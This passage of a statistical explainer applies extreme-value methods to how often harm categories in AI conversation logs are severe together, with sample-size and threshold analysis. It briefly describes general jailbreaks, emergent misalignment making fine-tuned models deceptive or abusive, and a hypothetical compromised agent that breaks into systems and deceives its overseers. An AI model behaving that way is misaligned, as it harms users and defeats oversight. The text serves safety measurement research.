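where b(t) grows more slowly than t. The first limit contains the angular measure and gives zero for joint extremes. The second is the hidden part. For these standardised values, b(t) grows roughly like t to the power eta.

In a log of a million conversations, the worst case for a single harm has a value of a million. If the factor L in the Ledford-Tawn model is about 1, the worst joint cases reach values of around 1,000 in both categories when the harms are independent, and around 63,000 when eta is 0.8. Dividing these joint values by a million would bring them close to zero, so the method divides by the approximate value of the worst joint cases instead.

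#### Measuring the angles that remain

The usual shares don't work well for this hidden part because its measure can have infinite total mass, which can't be turned into a histogram of proportions. *Multivariate Regular Variation on Cones* shows that this happens under exact independence, where so many conversations are very extreme in one harm and only moderately extreme in the other that the total mass near the axes is infinite.

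Mitra and Resnick (2010), in *Hidden Regular Variation*, solve this by dividing each conversation's values by the second-largest value instead of the sum. With two categories, the second-largest value is the smaller one, T, which the team already has from estimating eta. The team keeps the conversations with the largest T and records which category has the larger value and how many times larger than T it is.

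With a threshold of 100 for T, the example keeps A, C and E, whose ratios are 2, 1.6 and 9. B and D drop out because their smaller values are 4 and 2.5. Under exact independence, the ratio exceeds r with probability 1/r in the limit, so half of the joint extremes would have a ratio above 2 and a tenth would have one above 10.

The ratios help estimate how often two harms exceed unequal thresholds, which can't be estimated from eta alone. Suppose eta is 0.8 and 60 conversations in a log are among both the worst 1 in 10,000 for self-harm and the worst 1 in 1,000 for delusion. If both thresholds become ten times stricter, the expected number falls by a factor of about 18, to 3.4. With the ordinary angular measure, the estimate would be zero. *Living on the multi-dimensional edge* (2011) describes the main benefit of the method as giving non-zero estimates where ordinary regular variation gives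 zero.

Ranked scores are good enough for finding which harms are extreme together. In *Hidden regular variation and the rank transform*, Heffernan and Resnick (2005) prove that converting data to ranks preserves hidden regular variation, and they discuss applications to flood risk and Internet data.

But the hidden measure is a limit too, and the data in a log may be far from it. For a normal copula with a correlation of 0.9, the ratio should exceed 9 in about 31% of joint extremes in the limit, but in only about 8% of those whose milder harm is at the worst 1-in-1,000 level. A team should therefore trust the observed ratios only near the thresholds where it measured them.

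#### Three or more categories

Mass can also be hidden when some categories are asymptotically dependent. Mitra and Resnick give the example of the values X, 2X and Y, where X and Y are independent. In a log, X and 2X could be scores for self-harm and delusion, which rank conversations identically, and Y could be an unrelated score for cyber intrusion. The angular measure has mass on the edge between self-harm and delusion and at the corner for intrusion, but none inside the triangle. It therefore predicts no conversations that are severe in all three. But in a log of a billion conversations, about ten would be among the worst 1 in 10,000 for all three, because 10⁹ × (1/10,000)² = 10.

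Mitra and Resnick search for such cases in steps. They start with the ordinary angular measure and check whether any of its mass involves two or more categories. If not, they repeat the analysis with the second-largest values. If that reveals pairs but no triples, they move to the third-largest, and so on. At each step, they use Hill plots to check that the values have a power-law tail and density plots to check whether the remaining mass is close to zero. An analyst has to judge both kinds of plot by eye, and each step has fewer conversations than the last.

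### A thousand possible combinations

Ten harm categories have 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 subsets of two or more. The seven scales in the Claude study have 120, and the fourteen categories in the browser extension by Elangovan and colleagues have 16,369. A team with ten categories that keeps 2,000 extreme conversations has about two per subset on average, and fewer after excluding those that are extreme in only one harm.

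#### What the guarantees cover

Until recently, statisticians knew the large-sample distribution of the rank-based angular measure only for pairs of variables. For more variables, they knew that it converges to the right answer but little about its accuracy. Clémençon, Jalalzai and colleagues (2021), in *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications*, proved the first finite-sample bound on its error that holds in any number of dimensions. Apart from a bias term, the largest error over a collection of regions is at most of the order log k/√k, where k is the number of exceedances in each category. Clémençon and Sabourin (2026), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, still present this result as the state of the art.

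The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. It applies only to regions where every share is above some minimum. With two categories and a minimum of 0.1, its conditions require more than 576,000 exceedances in each category. If exceedances are the worst thousandth of conversations, the log must contain at least 576 million conversations. Even then, the bound is larger than the total mass of the measure, so it rules nothing out. Reducing just one of its terms to 5% of the total would take more than 900 million exceedances per category. The actual error is likely to be far smaller, and Clémençon and colleagues point out that other inequalities would give smaller constants. For now, a team that wants error bars must use resampling or simulation.

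The restriction to regions where every share is above a minimum matters more, because it excludes everything near the axes. With ten categories, the bound covers only conversations that are extreme in all ten harms, which are probably the rarest kind. A team can apply the bound to self-harm and delusion alone by ignoring the other eight scores. The team then learns how often those two are extreme together, but not how often this happens without a third harm also being extreme. Clémençon and Sabourin call the exclusion unsurprising because regions near the axes are a recurrent problem in multivariate extremes.

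The bias term is the gap between the distribution at the chosen threshold and its limit. In the earlier table, this gap is the 54% of mass in the middle, where the limit has none. Collecting ten times as many conversations doesn't reduce it unless the team also raises the threshold.

#### Looking for a few active subsets

One way to handle 1,013 combinations is to assume that most never occur. Clémençon and Sabourin describe methods that look for the groups of variables that become extreme together, assuming that these groups are few and only moderately large. Researchers have used these methods in hydrology and aviation.

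The simplest version treats shares below a cutoff as zero. Suppose a conversation has shares of 0.52 for self-harm, 0.41 for delusion and 0.05 for emotional reliance, and the other seven categories add up to 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.1, the team assigns the conversation to the subset of self-harm and delusion. After doing this for every extreme conversation, the team counts how many fall into each subset and discards the subsets with very few as noise.

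The result depends on the cutoff. At 0.04, the same conversation would belong to a subset of three harms. If emotional reliance usually has a share close to the cutoff, a single pattern splits into two subsets, each with half the conversations. Some later methods allow for less clear-cut patterns.

For a safety team, discarding the small subsets is the riskiest step. If five of 2,000 extreme conversations combine cyber intrusion, deception and violence, a rule that drops subsets below 1% would remove them, although they may be the most important cases in the log. Someone should read the conversations in a small subset before discarding it.

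Other approaches avoid listing subsets. One is to cluster conversations with similar shares and summarize the measure with a few typical profiles. Boulin and Bücher assume that a small number of unobserved factors drive all the extremes, and that each category is a weighted mixture of these factors. With three factors behind ten harms, the team would estimate a distribution on a triangle instead of a nine-dimensional shape. The factors can be identified only if each has at least one category that depends on it alone, and harm categories may not meet this condition. Boulin and Bücher used the model to estimate the risk that most wind turbines in a region stand still at the same time.

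Any of these methods that relies on the ordinary angular measure has the same blind spot. With ten asymptotically independent harms, the factor model would need ten factors and simplify nothing. Counting subsets would turn up many combinations at a moderate threshold, then fewer as the threshold rose, until only single harms remained. Some newer subset methods therefore use hidden regular variation, which lets each combination become rare at its own rate.

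## Three or more categories and shared causes

With ten harm categories, a team could check only the 45 pairs instead of all 1,013 subsets of two or more. However, finding that no two harms tend to be severe together doesn't guarantee that no three do.

### Pairwise and mutual asymptotic independence

Das and Fasen-Hartmann separate two conditions that are easy to confuse. A set of categories has pairwise asymptotic independence if chi is 0 for every pair. Mutual asymptotic independence requires more. For every group S of two or more categories and every category j in it,

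P(all of S are extreme) / P(all of S except j are extreme) → 0

as the threshold rises. In other words, however many harms are already severe in a conversation, the chance that one more is severe too must shrink to nothing. For groups of two, this is just the pairwise condition, so mutual asymptotic independence implies the pairwise kind.

Their counterexample to the reverse starts with two independent random scores for each conversation. One of the three categories, chosen at random for each conversation, gets the smaller of the two scores, and the other two categories get one score each. If any two categories are extreme, both original scores must be high, so the third category is extreme too.

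If p is the share of conversations above the threshold in each category, the probability that a given pair is jointly extreme is about 2.25p². In a log of a billion conversations with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, that gives about 22 joint extremes per pair, compared with 10 under independence. The same 22 conversations appear in all three pairs, so each is severe in all three harms. Under independence, we would expect one such conversation in a thousand logs of this size. But chi is 0 for every pair and eta is 1/2, the value for exact independence, so an analyst would probably report from these pairwise measures that the harms are nearly unrelated.

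#### The normal copula can fail too

This example is artificial, but the same thing can happen with a normal copula, which many analysts would fit by default. According to Das and Fasen-Hartmann, a normal copula has mutual asymptotic independence only if, for every subset of categories, each row of that subset's inverted correlation matrix has a positive sum. For three categories, this means that mutual asymptotic independence fails if two of the correlations add up to at least 1 plus the third.

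Suppose self-harm and delusion have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with emotional reliance. The condition fails because 0.85 + 0.85 is more than 1 + 0.6. Emotional reliance behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the other two scores, and when both are very high, we expect emotional reliance to be even higher. In a log of a billion conversations, about 4,900 would be among the worst 1 in 10,000 for both self-harm and delusion, and more than three quarters of those would also be among the worst 1 in 10,000 for emotional reliance. As the threshold rises, that share approaches 1, even though chi is 0 for all three pairs by Sibuya's result.

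Even if every group of three categories passes, a group of four can fail. More generally, for any k smaller than the number of categories, there is a normal copula in which every group of k categories passes and some group of k + 1 fails. Das and Fasen-Hartmann also work out the worst case when only groups of up to k have been checked. If fewer than k harms are severe, the probability that another particular harm is severe too must go to 0 in the limit. If k or more are severe, it can be as high as 1. Pairwise checks therefore limit the probability of a second severe harm given one, but not the probability of a third given two.

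A team can guard against this without testing every subset. For each conversation, it counts the categories in which the conversation exceeds the severity threshold, and it tabulates the counts. If ten categories were independent and 1 in 10,000 conversations were severe in each, a billion conversations would include, on average, about 450 that are severe in exactly two categories and 0.12 that are severe in exactly three. Even a handful of conversations that are severe in three or more would therefore be strong evidence of dependence, and someone could read all of them.

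### Shared safeguards and shared causes

The Marshall-Olkin model, which engineers use to study how parts of a system fail, shows how dependence among several harms can arise. Random shocks arrive over time, and each strikes a particular subset of the components. With three components, there are seven kinds of shock: three that strike one component, three that strike two, and one that strikes all three.

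To apply this to a log, suppose that each shock is a safeguard that activates at a random moment and stops one or more harms from getting worse. A harm's severity score is the time until the first safeguard covering it activates. The waiting times for the seven safeguards are independent and exponential, with the same rate, which we can set to 1.

Four of the seven safeguards cover any given harm. The harm is still escalating at time t only if none of the four has acted, which has probability e^(−4t). Call this p. Two given harms are both still escalating only if none of the six safeguards that cover at least one of them has acted, and for all three harms it is all seven:

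P(two given harms are extreme) = e^(−6t) = p^1.5

P(all three are extreme) = e^(−7t) = p^1.75

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, two harms are jointly extreme with probability 1 in a million, and all three with probability 1 in ten million. If the harms were independent, all three would be extreme with probability 1 in a trillion, so triple extremes are 100,000 times as common under the model.

Yet these harms have mutual asymptotic independence, the strictest condition in this section. That is a poor reason to ignore triple failures. If two of the harms are extreme at the 1 in 10,000 level, the third is also extreme with probability 10%. This probability falls to 1% only when the threshold is 10,000 times stricter, at 1 in 100 million.

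The model also suggests a risk in relying on broad safeguards. Suppose a company gives them more weight, so that each safeguard's rate is proportional to the number of harms it covers. At the same threshold, the probability that all three harms are extreme is then 1 in a million, ten times as high as before, because all three go unchecked when one broad safeguard fails to act. A team that looked only at the rate of each harm would miss this increase.

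#### The other tail

The result is very different if the shocks cause the harms. Suppose each of the same seven shocks sets off one or more harms, and the earlier it arrives, the worse the harm. The extreme cases are then those with very short waiting times, and more than one shock almost never arrives in so short a time. Four kinds of shock can set off self-harm. Two of them also set off delusion, and one of those two sets off all three harms. So however high the threshold, about half of the self-harm extremes are also delusion extremes, and about a quarter are extreme in all three harms. The same proportion of one half holds for every pair of harms, so chi is 0.5 for each pair.

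Li (2016), in *Operator Tail Dependence of Copulas*, analyses the two-component version and describes the same contrast between ordinary tail dependence at one end of the distribution and only a weaker, hidden form at the other. *Modelling cross-border systemic risk in the European banking sector* (2014) applies the model to bank failures in two countries. In that application, the common-shock parameter is the coefficient of tail dependence, and a value above 0.5 means that common shocks matter more than those that hit only one country.

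The table gives the expected number of joint extremes for each case in a log of a billion conversations, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

| How the harms are related | Severe in a given pair | Severe in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly independent | 10 | 0.001 |
| One score is the smaller of the other two | 22 | 22 |
| Shared safeguards, equal rates | 1,000 | 100 |
| Shared causes, equal rates | 50,000 | 25,000 |

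Only the last row is asymptotically dependent. A team can tell the last two rows apart by raising the threshold for what counts as extreme. With shared safeguards, the share of one harm's extremes that are also extreme for another harm falls from 10% at the worst 1 in 100 to 1% at the worst 1 in 10,000, but with shared causes it stays at 50%.

### Joint failures of 67 language models

The nearest measurement on frontier models concerns wrong answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) studied how much a company can gain by sending each question to the model likely to answer it best, or by letting several models vote. Neither method helps if every model is wrong, so the rate at which they all fail together limits the gain. Practitioners usually look at the correlation between the errors of each pair of models, and Chen tested whether that correlation predicts how often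 all the models fail.

The test used 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

For each pair of models, Chen chose the normal copula correlation that reproduces how often both were wrong. A simulation using all these correlations predicted an all-fail rate of 2.3%, or about 8 problems instead of 17. Using one average correlation for every pair gave 2.1%.

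Chen tried a Clayton copula to test whether the normal copula fails because it is asymptotically independent. The Clayton copula is asymptotically dependent at the end where the models fail, but it predicted 2.6%, still only half the observed rate.

#### Why pairs cannot determine the all-fail rate

Chen proves that pairwise data cannot determine the all-fail rate for three or more models. One counterexample is enough to prove this. The table gives one with three models, A, B and C, and four questions, showing which models are wrong on each question in two different cases.

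| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B | A |
| 3 | A, C | B |
| 4 | B, C | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise statistic is the same, including any correlation coefficient. But the three models never all fail on the same question in the first case, while in the second they all fail on one of the four.

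The argument works for any yes/no columns, including labels for severe harm. Suppose a log has 1,000 severe conversations for each of three harms, and each pair of harms has 100 joint extremes (conversations severe in both). The number of conversations severe in all three could be anything from 0 to 100. If it is 0, the joint extremes are 300 different conversations, each severe in two harms, and if it is 100, the same 100 conversations are the joint extremes for every pair.

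Chen proposes that there are more joint failures than expected because every model fails on certain questions. In the simplest version, each question has a fixed probability of being one of these, and the models err independently on the rest. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of questions, and each gets 20% of the rest wrong. Two models then fail together on 8.8% of questions, and ten models on 5.0%. Adding more models can't push the rate below 5%, whereas the rate predicted by a normal copula with one common correlation below 1 keeps falling towards 0.

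The data fit this pattern. Chen drew random subsets of the 67 models and compared the observed rate with the rate predicted from the average correlation. The two rates were equal for subsets of two models, but the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate for all 67 (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

Some of these failures may be due to wrong answer keys or a grading program that can't parse correct answers, since either would make all 67 models appear to fail. The best model scored only 83.6% on these problems, which seems low for a frontier model of 2026 on school competition mathematics. In a separate test on programming problems, Chen kept only problems whose accepted solution passed the grader. All 18 models failed on 5 of the remaining 63, and the copula fitted to every pair still underpredicted joint failures by a factor of 1.7. Bad answer keys are therefore unlikely to explain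 all the joint failures, although five events is a very small sample.

Question format also mattered a great deal. Each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options and gave the questions to 18 models, all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. With multiple choice, some model in a large pool will probably guess correctly.

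#### The correlation of 0/1 errors

An earlier version of the analysis suggested a much larger gap. It used a smaller pool of models and a mix of easier benchmarks. All 15 models failed the same 16 of 480 questions (3.3%), while the normal copula seemed to predict only 0.11%, 30 times less. Most of that gap came from using the wrong kind of correlation.

To fit the copula, Chen had coded each answer as 0 if right and 1 if wrong, correlated these columns and entered the result as the correlation of the normal copula. But the copula describes hidden continuous scores, and cutting scores into 0 and 1 weakens their correlation. If two labels each mark a share p of cases, and a share c of the cases with one label also have the other, the correlation between the labels is

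(c − p) / (1 − p).

For the normal pair with a correlation of 0.8 from earlier sections, labels that mark the worst tenth in each category have a correlation of 0.51. The correlation between labels falls to 0.37 for the worst hundredth and 0.26 for the worst thousandth, although the underlying dependence hasn't changed. An analyst who entered 0.37 into a normal copula would expect about 8% of the worst hundredth in one category to be in the worst hundredth of the other, but the true share is 38%.

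The right input is the tetrachoric correlation, the two-label version of the polychoric correlation described earlier. It is the correlation that two jointly normal variables must have to produce the observed number of joint cases. For the 67 models, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.53 for the raw 0/1 errors. Using 0.53 would have made the gap look like a factor of 32 instead of 2.5. This mistake is likely to be worse for harm categories, because severe harms are much rarer than wrong answers and the raw correlation shrinks further as labels become rarer.

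#### What carries over to harm categories

The counterexample and the advice on correlations apply directly to a log because both are mathematical and don't depend on what the columns mean. A team that wants to know how often four harms are severe together has to count those conversations, because it can't calculate the number from the six pairwise figures.

The factor of 2.5 doesn't carry over to harm categories. Chen's columns are models answering the same question, and a hard question is an obvious reason for them all to fail. Self-harm, cyber intrusion and hate speech in one conversation may have no such shared cause. The factor also applies to 67 columns. In the same data there was no gap for two columns and presumably only a small one for three or four, the numbers that matter most to a safety team.

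The failures are also wrong answers, not harms or extreme events. An answer is either right or wrong, so there is no threshold to raise to see whether the share of joint failures would level off or fall to 0. The study therefore can't show which class of tail dependence the failures belong to. With 17 joint failures in the main test, adding or removing a few bad questions would change the estimate noticeably.

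### Which causes could harm categories share?

A shared cause can affect a single conversation or a whole model, and only the first kind necessarily puts several harms in the same row of the log.

#### A user in crisis or a compromised agent

A user's crisis is the clearest candidate for a shared cause. The suicide in Moore and colleagues' logs and the acute crises in the Claude study make this plausible, but neither study shows how often one crisis makes several harms severe at once.

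Even if a crisis only makes each harm more likely, without otherwise linking the harms, it has a much larger effect on triples than on pairs. In the earlier example, where 1% of conversations are about personal crises, conversations severe in two harms were over 80 times as common as they would be if the harms were independent. With a third harm at the same rates, conversations severe in all three are about 7,500 times as common as under independence. In general, if a condition affects a share w of the log and d harms are otherwise independent, all d can be severe together up to (1/w)^(d−1) times as often as under independence.

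A compromised agent could have a similar effect, because it may need several kinds of harmful behaviour to reach a single harmful goal. An agent that breaks into an outside system, as in the attack on Hugging Face, also has a reason to deceive its overseers. A shared goal links harm categories more directly than a higher rate of unrelated accidents does, but no published study seems to report how often these behaviours occur in the same run.

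#### Failures of refusal

A general jailbreak, which makes a model comply with many kinds of harmful request, can work only if the model's defences against different harms have something in common. There is now good evidence that they do. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the weights in three open models that support one kind of harmful answer, such as answers about malware. They set these weights to zero, except for those that also matter for ordinary tasks. This changed at most one weight in 100,000 but also sharply reduced harmful answers about other subjects, such as hate speech and physical harm. To keep the test fair, they excluded requests that belonged to both categories.

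The experiment shows that different harms depend on some of the same weights. Orgad and colleagues note that these weights are necessary but not sufficient, since a model needs many other parts to produce a harmful answer. A shared weakness also doesn't mean that the harms will appear together in one conversation. Someone who gets past the safeguards to obtain malware has little reason to ask for hate speech as well. A jailbreak that spreads online could therefore raise the rates of both harms in the same week but add few joint extremes at the conversation level. A team that suspects this should also count joint extremes per user and compare how the rates of different harms change from day to day.

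Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on how much the defences have in common. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) ran a factor analysis on models' responses to harmful prompts, looking for a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated results. One factor dominated, and the paper concludes that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. The factor analysis does not fully support this conclusion, because a single factor would also appear if some companies put more work into every kind of safety.

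*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) needed three factors to describe the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. How strictly a model refuses correlated moderately with how it handles context-dependent harm (0.65), but almost not at all with the factor that includes truthfulness (0.01). A failure of refusal could therefore raise the rates of malware and hate speech together without changing the rate of deception.

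#### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that one event can raise several harm rates comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Researchers first saw it after training a model to write insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after training. To rule out ordinary carry-over, they removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. For nearly all the datasets, they also trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and these copies hardly changed.

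The scale runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate). Averaged over the datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.73 for hallucination, 0.64 for deception, 0.64 for abusive content and 0.18 for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.41, 0.45, 0.31 and 0.08. One narrow change in training raised several harm rates at once, but by very different amounts. Part of Ministral's increase may reflect a loss of ability, since its scores on ordinary tasks fell by almost seven percentage points.

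The pattern also differs between models. Gemma-4-31B moved by 0.43 for deception and by less than 0.07 for everything else. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the training method reached only some parts of its unusual architecture. These were the two newest models in the test, so the effect may be weaker in current models, although two cases don't establish a trend. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. For example, the apparent ability of a few good examples to undo the misalignment almost at once depended largely on the length of the responses.

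Domingues and colleagues tested each behaviour with its own set of prompts, so their results give a model's rate of each behaviour but don't show whether a single answer was, for example, both deceptive and abusive. Suppose a company used such a model for 1% of its conversations, and the harms were independent within that 1%. By the formula above, joint extremes could still be up to 100 times as common for two harms, and up to 10,000 times as common for three, as they would be if the harms were independent across all conversations. Chi would still be 0, as with pooled topics. The harms could become asymptotically dependent only if the change in training also linked their worst cases within the same conversation.

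The way researchers measure harms can also make their rates rise together. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. In three harm categories, the ranking depended more on the choice of benchmark than on the harm it was supposed to measure. Two harms can therefore seem to share a cause simply because they were measured with the same benchmark. Before looking for a common fault in its model, a company should check whether the harms still rise together when it measures each with a different benchmark.

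## How many joint extremes a sample must contain

The precision of estimates of chi(u) and eta depends mainly on the number of joint extremes in the log, and even a log with many conversations can contain very few.

### When no joint extremes turn up

Suppose a team has a log of 30,000 conversations and sets the threshold for each harm category at the worst 1 in 1,000, which gives 30 exceedances per category. If no conversation exceeds the thresholds for both self-harm and delusion, the estimate of chi(u) is 0, but this doesn't rule out that the two harms occur together.

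To find out how large the true chi(u) could be, treat the 30 self-harm exceedances as independent, each with a probability c of being an exceedance for delusion too. The probability that none of them is equals (1 − c)³⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of c that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − c)³⁰ = 0.05, so c = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

A normal copula with a correlation of 0.6 has almost exactly this chi(u) at the worst 1 in 1,000. Joint extremes are about 95 times as common under that copula as they would be under independence, but about 1 in 20 logs of this size would still contain none.

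With k exceedances and no joint extremes, the limit is roughly 3/k. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 exceedances per category, or 300,000 conversations. Raising the threshold increases the limit. If only the worst 1 in 10,000 conversations count as extreme, the log of 30,000 has three exceedances per category, and the limit is 63%.

An estimate of chi(u) based on only a few joint extremes is also imprecise. If three of the 30 exceedances coincide, the 95% interval runs from 2% to 27%. If 30 of 300 coincide, it runs from about 7% to 14%.

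A small log can be enough to show that severe cases of two harms coincide more often than chance, even when it is too small to show how much more often. If the harms were independent, the log of 30,000 would contain 0.03 joint extremes on average. The chance of finding even one would be about 3%, and the chance of finding two would be less than 1 in 2,000.

### How many are needed for eta

Draisma, Drees and colleagues (2004), in *Bivariate tail estimation*, worked out how much estimates of eta vary from sample to sample. If a team uses the m largest values of T, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with a standard error of σ/√m. For the generalised Pareto fit,

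σ² = (1 + eta)² × (1 − chi) × (1 − 2 × chi × a × b).

For the Hill estimator, eta² replaces (1 + eta)². The numbers a and b measure how quickly joint extremes become more common when only one of the two thresholds drops. Under asymptotic dependence they sum to 1, so each is 1/2 for a symmetric pair. Under asymptotic independence, chi is 0, and σ is 1 + eta for the generalised Pareto fit and eta for the Hill estimator.

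This gives a sample size. Suppose the team wants to tell an eta of 0.8 from an eta of 1. It presumes that eta is 1 and rejects this if the estimate is too low. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting wrongly and wants an 80% chance of rejecting if eta is really 0.8. For a symmetric pair with an eta of 1 and a chi of 0.2, σ² is 4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 2.88, so σ is 1.70. If eta is 0.8, σ is 1.80. The gap of 0.2 has to cover 1.645 standard errors for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% chance:

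0.2 = (1.645 × 1.70 + 0.84 × 1.80) / √m, so m ≈ 464.

Under the normal copula with a correlation of 0.6, a million conversations contain about 95 joint extremes at the worst 1 in 1,000. The team therefore needs about 4.9 million conversations, over 160 times as many as in the log above.

The table gives the requirement for other values of eta, with the same error rates.

| True eta | Joint extremes needed, generalised Pareto fit | Joint extremes needed, Hill estimator |
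|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 198 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 464 | 107 |
| 0.9 | 1,928 | 464 |

The Hill estimator needs far fewer joint extremes, but it is more prone to bias, which these numbers don't account for. The smallest numbers in its column are also too small for a large-sample formula to be reliable.

All the figures assume that conversations are independent and that the comparison is with a chi of 0.2. If chi were barely above 0, σ would be 2 under an eta of 1, and the 464 would become about 580. The number of conversations also depends on the copula, so a pair with the same eta but a tenth as many joint extremes at the threshold would need a log ten times as large.

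The top row is less encouraging than it looks, because 66 joint extremes at the worst 1 in 1,000 require 66 million conversations if the two harms are exactly independent. In that case chi(u) is more useful than eta. A million conversations would contain about one joint extreme and 1,000 exceedances per category, which is enough to put an upper limit of about half a percent on chi(u).

### Choosing the threshold

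Ferreira (2016), in *Estimating the Coefficient of Asymptotic Tail Independence*, describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between variance and bias. A lower threshold makes the estimate less noisy but more biased, because it includes milder cases. The table shows this trade-off for the Hill estimator in a log of five million conversations, again using the normal copula with a true eta of 0.80.

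| Threshold | Joint extremes | Average estimate | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 9,400 | 0.77 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 470 | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 0.78 | 0.47 to 1.10 |

The narrowest interval, based on 9,400 joint extremes, misses the true value because its formula covers only random variation, which is smaller than the bias at that sample size. When the threshold is the worst 1 in 10,000, the interval contains every value from near independence to asymptotic dependence. If the company collects ten times as much data, it should use a good part of it to raise the threshold, since a larger sample at the same threshold narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

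The bias is much larger for other copulas. Draisma and colleagues simulated samples of 1,000 points from a bivariate Cauchy distribution, which is asymptotically dependent, so the true eta is 1. The Hill estimate of eta averaged 0.93 using the 40 largest values, 0.89 using 80 and 0.84 using 120. Using the 120 largest values, a test at the nominal 5% level wrongly rejected asymptotic dependence in about four out of five samples.

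A team that saw only the estimate from the 120 largest values could not notice this. If it plotted the estimate for every number of values from 20 to 200, it would see the estimate move steadily away from 1 and know that the low thresholds were the cause. A report should therefore show estimates over a range of thresholds, with an interval at each one. Das and Liu likewise look for a range of thresholds over which their measure of tail association is stable. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, though, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate studies.

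### Two tests with opposite starting points

A team deciding between the two classes can take either one as the null hypothesis, and Kiriliouk and colleagues describe a test for each choice.

The sample sizes above are for the test that presumes asymptotic dependence. The team estimates eta and rejects asymptotic dependence if the estimate is below 1 − 1.645σ/√m.

To decide whether to presume asymptotic independence, the team counts the conversations that are extreme in at least one category. With k exceedances in each of two categories, this count is 2k minus the number of joint extremes. A large shortfall from 2k suggests dependence, but it can't be tested directly because under asymptotic independence the shortfall shrinks so fast, relative to √k, that there is no distribution to compare it with. Hüsler and Li solved this in 2009 by taking the thresholds from one half of the sample and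 counting exceedances in the other half, which adds random variation of a known kind. One version of their test takes the largest deviation over a grid of thresholds, multiplies it by √k, and rejects independence if the result exceeds 4.956, where k is now the number of exceedances in each half.

#### Why a small log rejects neither

Neither test can do much with a sample as small as the log of 30,000 conversations. At the worst 1 in 1,000, the log would have about three joint extremes under the normal copula. To reject dependence, the estimate of eta would have to be below 1 − 1.645 × 1.70/√3, or about −0.6, but eta can't be negative. For the test of independence, each half of the log has 15 exceedances, so the overlap adds about √15 × chi(u) to the test statistic. This is 0.8 if chi(u) is 0.2. Even if the two harms were always severe together, it would be 3.9, which is below the 4.956 needed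 to reject independence.

So the same log is "consistent with asymptotic independence" and "consistent with asymptotic dependence", and a team could truthfully publish whichever phrase it preferred.

With a large log, both tests can reject. In about five million conversations under the same normal copula, the test that presumes asymptotic dependence correctly rejects it about 80% of the time. But chi(u) is still 0.095 at the worst 1 in 1,000, and with about 2,500 exceedances per half it contributes √2,500 × 0.095, or about 4.7. The other test would therefore also reject asymptotic independence in roughly half of such logs, although the true chi is 0. At the worst 1 in 100, it would do so almost every time. Rejecting asymptotic independence at a moderate threshold may only mean that the harms overlap at that threshold.

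#### Which mistake costs more

The dangerous mistake for a safety team is to treat harms as asymptotically independent when their worst cases keep coinciding. A team that presumes independence and has only a small log will almost always miss this dependence, because the test fails to reject independence and the team takes that as confirmation. A team that presumes dependence may overestimate joint failures when its log is small, but that is usually the less dangerous error, as the earlier example of one billion conversations showed. De Carvalho and Ramos point out in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* that asymptotic independence is common in real data, so presuming dependence will often be wrong. Dependence is still the better default here, because a team that wants to claim safety then has to produce the evidence for it.

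The 5% error rate of that test isn't guaranteed. In another simulation, Draisma and colleagues used samples of 1,000 from an asymptotically dependent distribution with a chi of about 0.32. The test based on the generalised Pareto fit wrongly rejected asymptotic dependence in 14% of samples when it used the 80 largest values of T, and in 42% when it used the 240 largest. For the normal copula with a correlation of 0.6, where rejecting is correct, the test failed to reject in 38% of samples with 80 values but only 5% with 240. The lower threshold made the test better at detecting asymptotic independence, partly because the test rejected more often whether or not rejection was correct. Getting 240 joint extremes from 1,000 normal points also requires a threshold that includes almost two fifths of each margin, and few people would call those cases extreme.

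Real data can also fail to settle whether two variables are asymptotically dependent. For weekly losses on JP Morgan and IBM shares, Kiriliouk and colleagues rejected dependence at every threshold and could not reject independence. For Citibank and IBM, the results of both tests changed with the threshold. Draisma and colleagues studied wave heights and water levels off the Dutch coast. They rejected asymptotic dependence with a generalised Pareto fit over the most stable range of thresholds, but not with another estimator. They settled on asymptotic independence after considering how each estimator had performed in the simulations. An earlier analysis of the sea wall they studied had assumed dependence.

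### Five checks on a tail estimate

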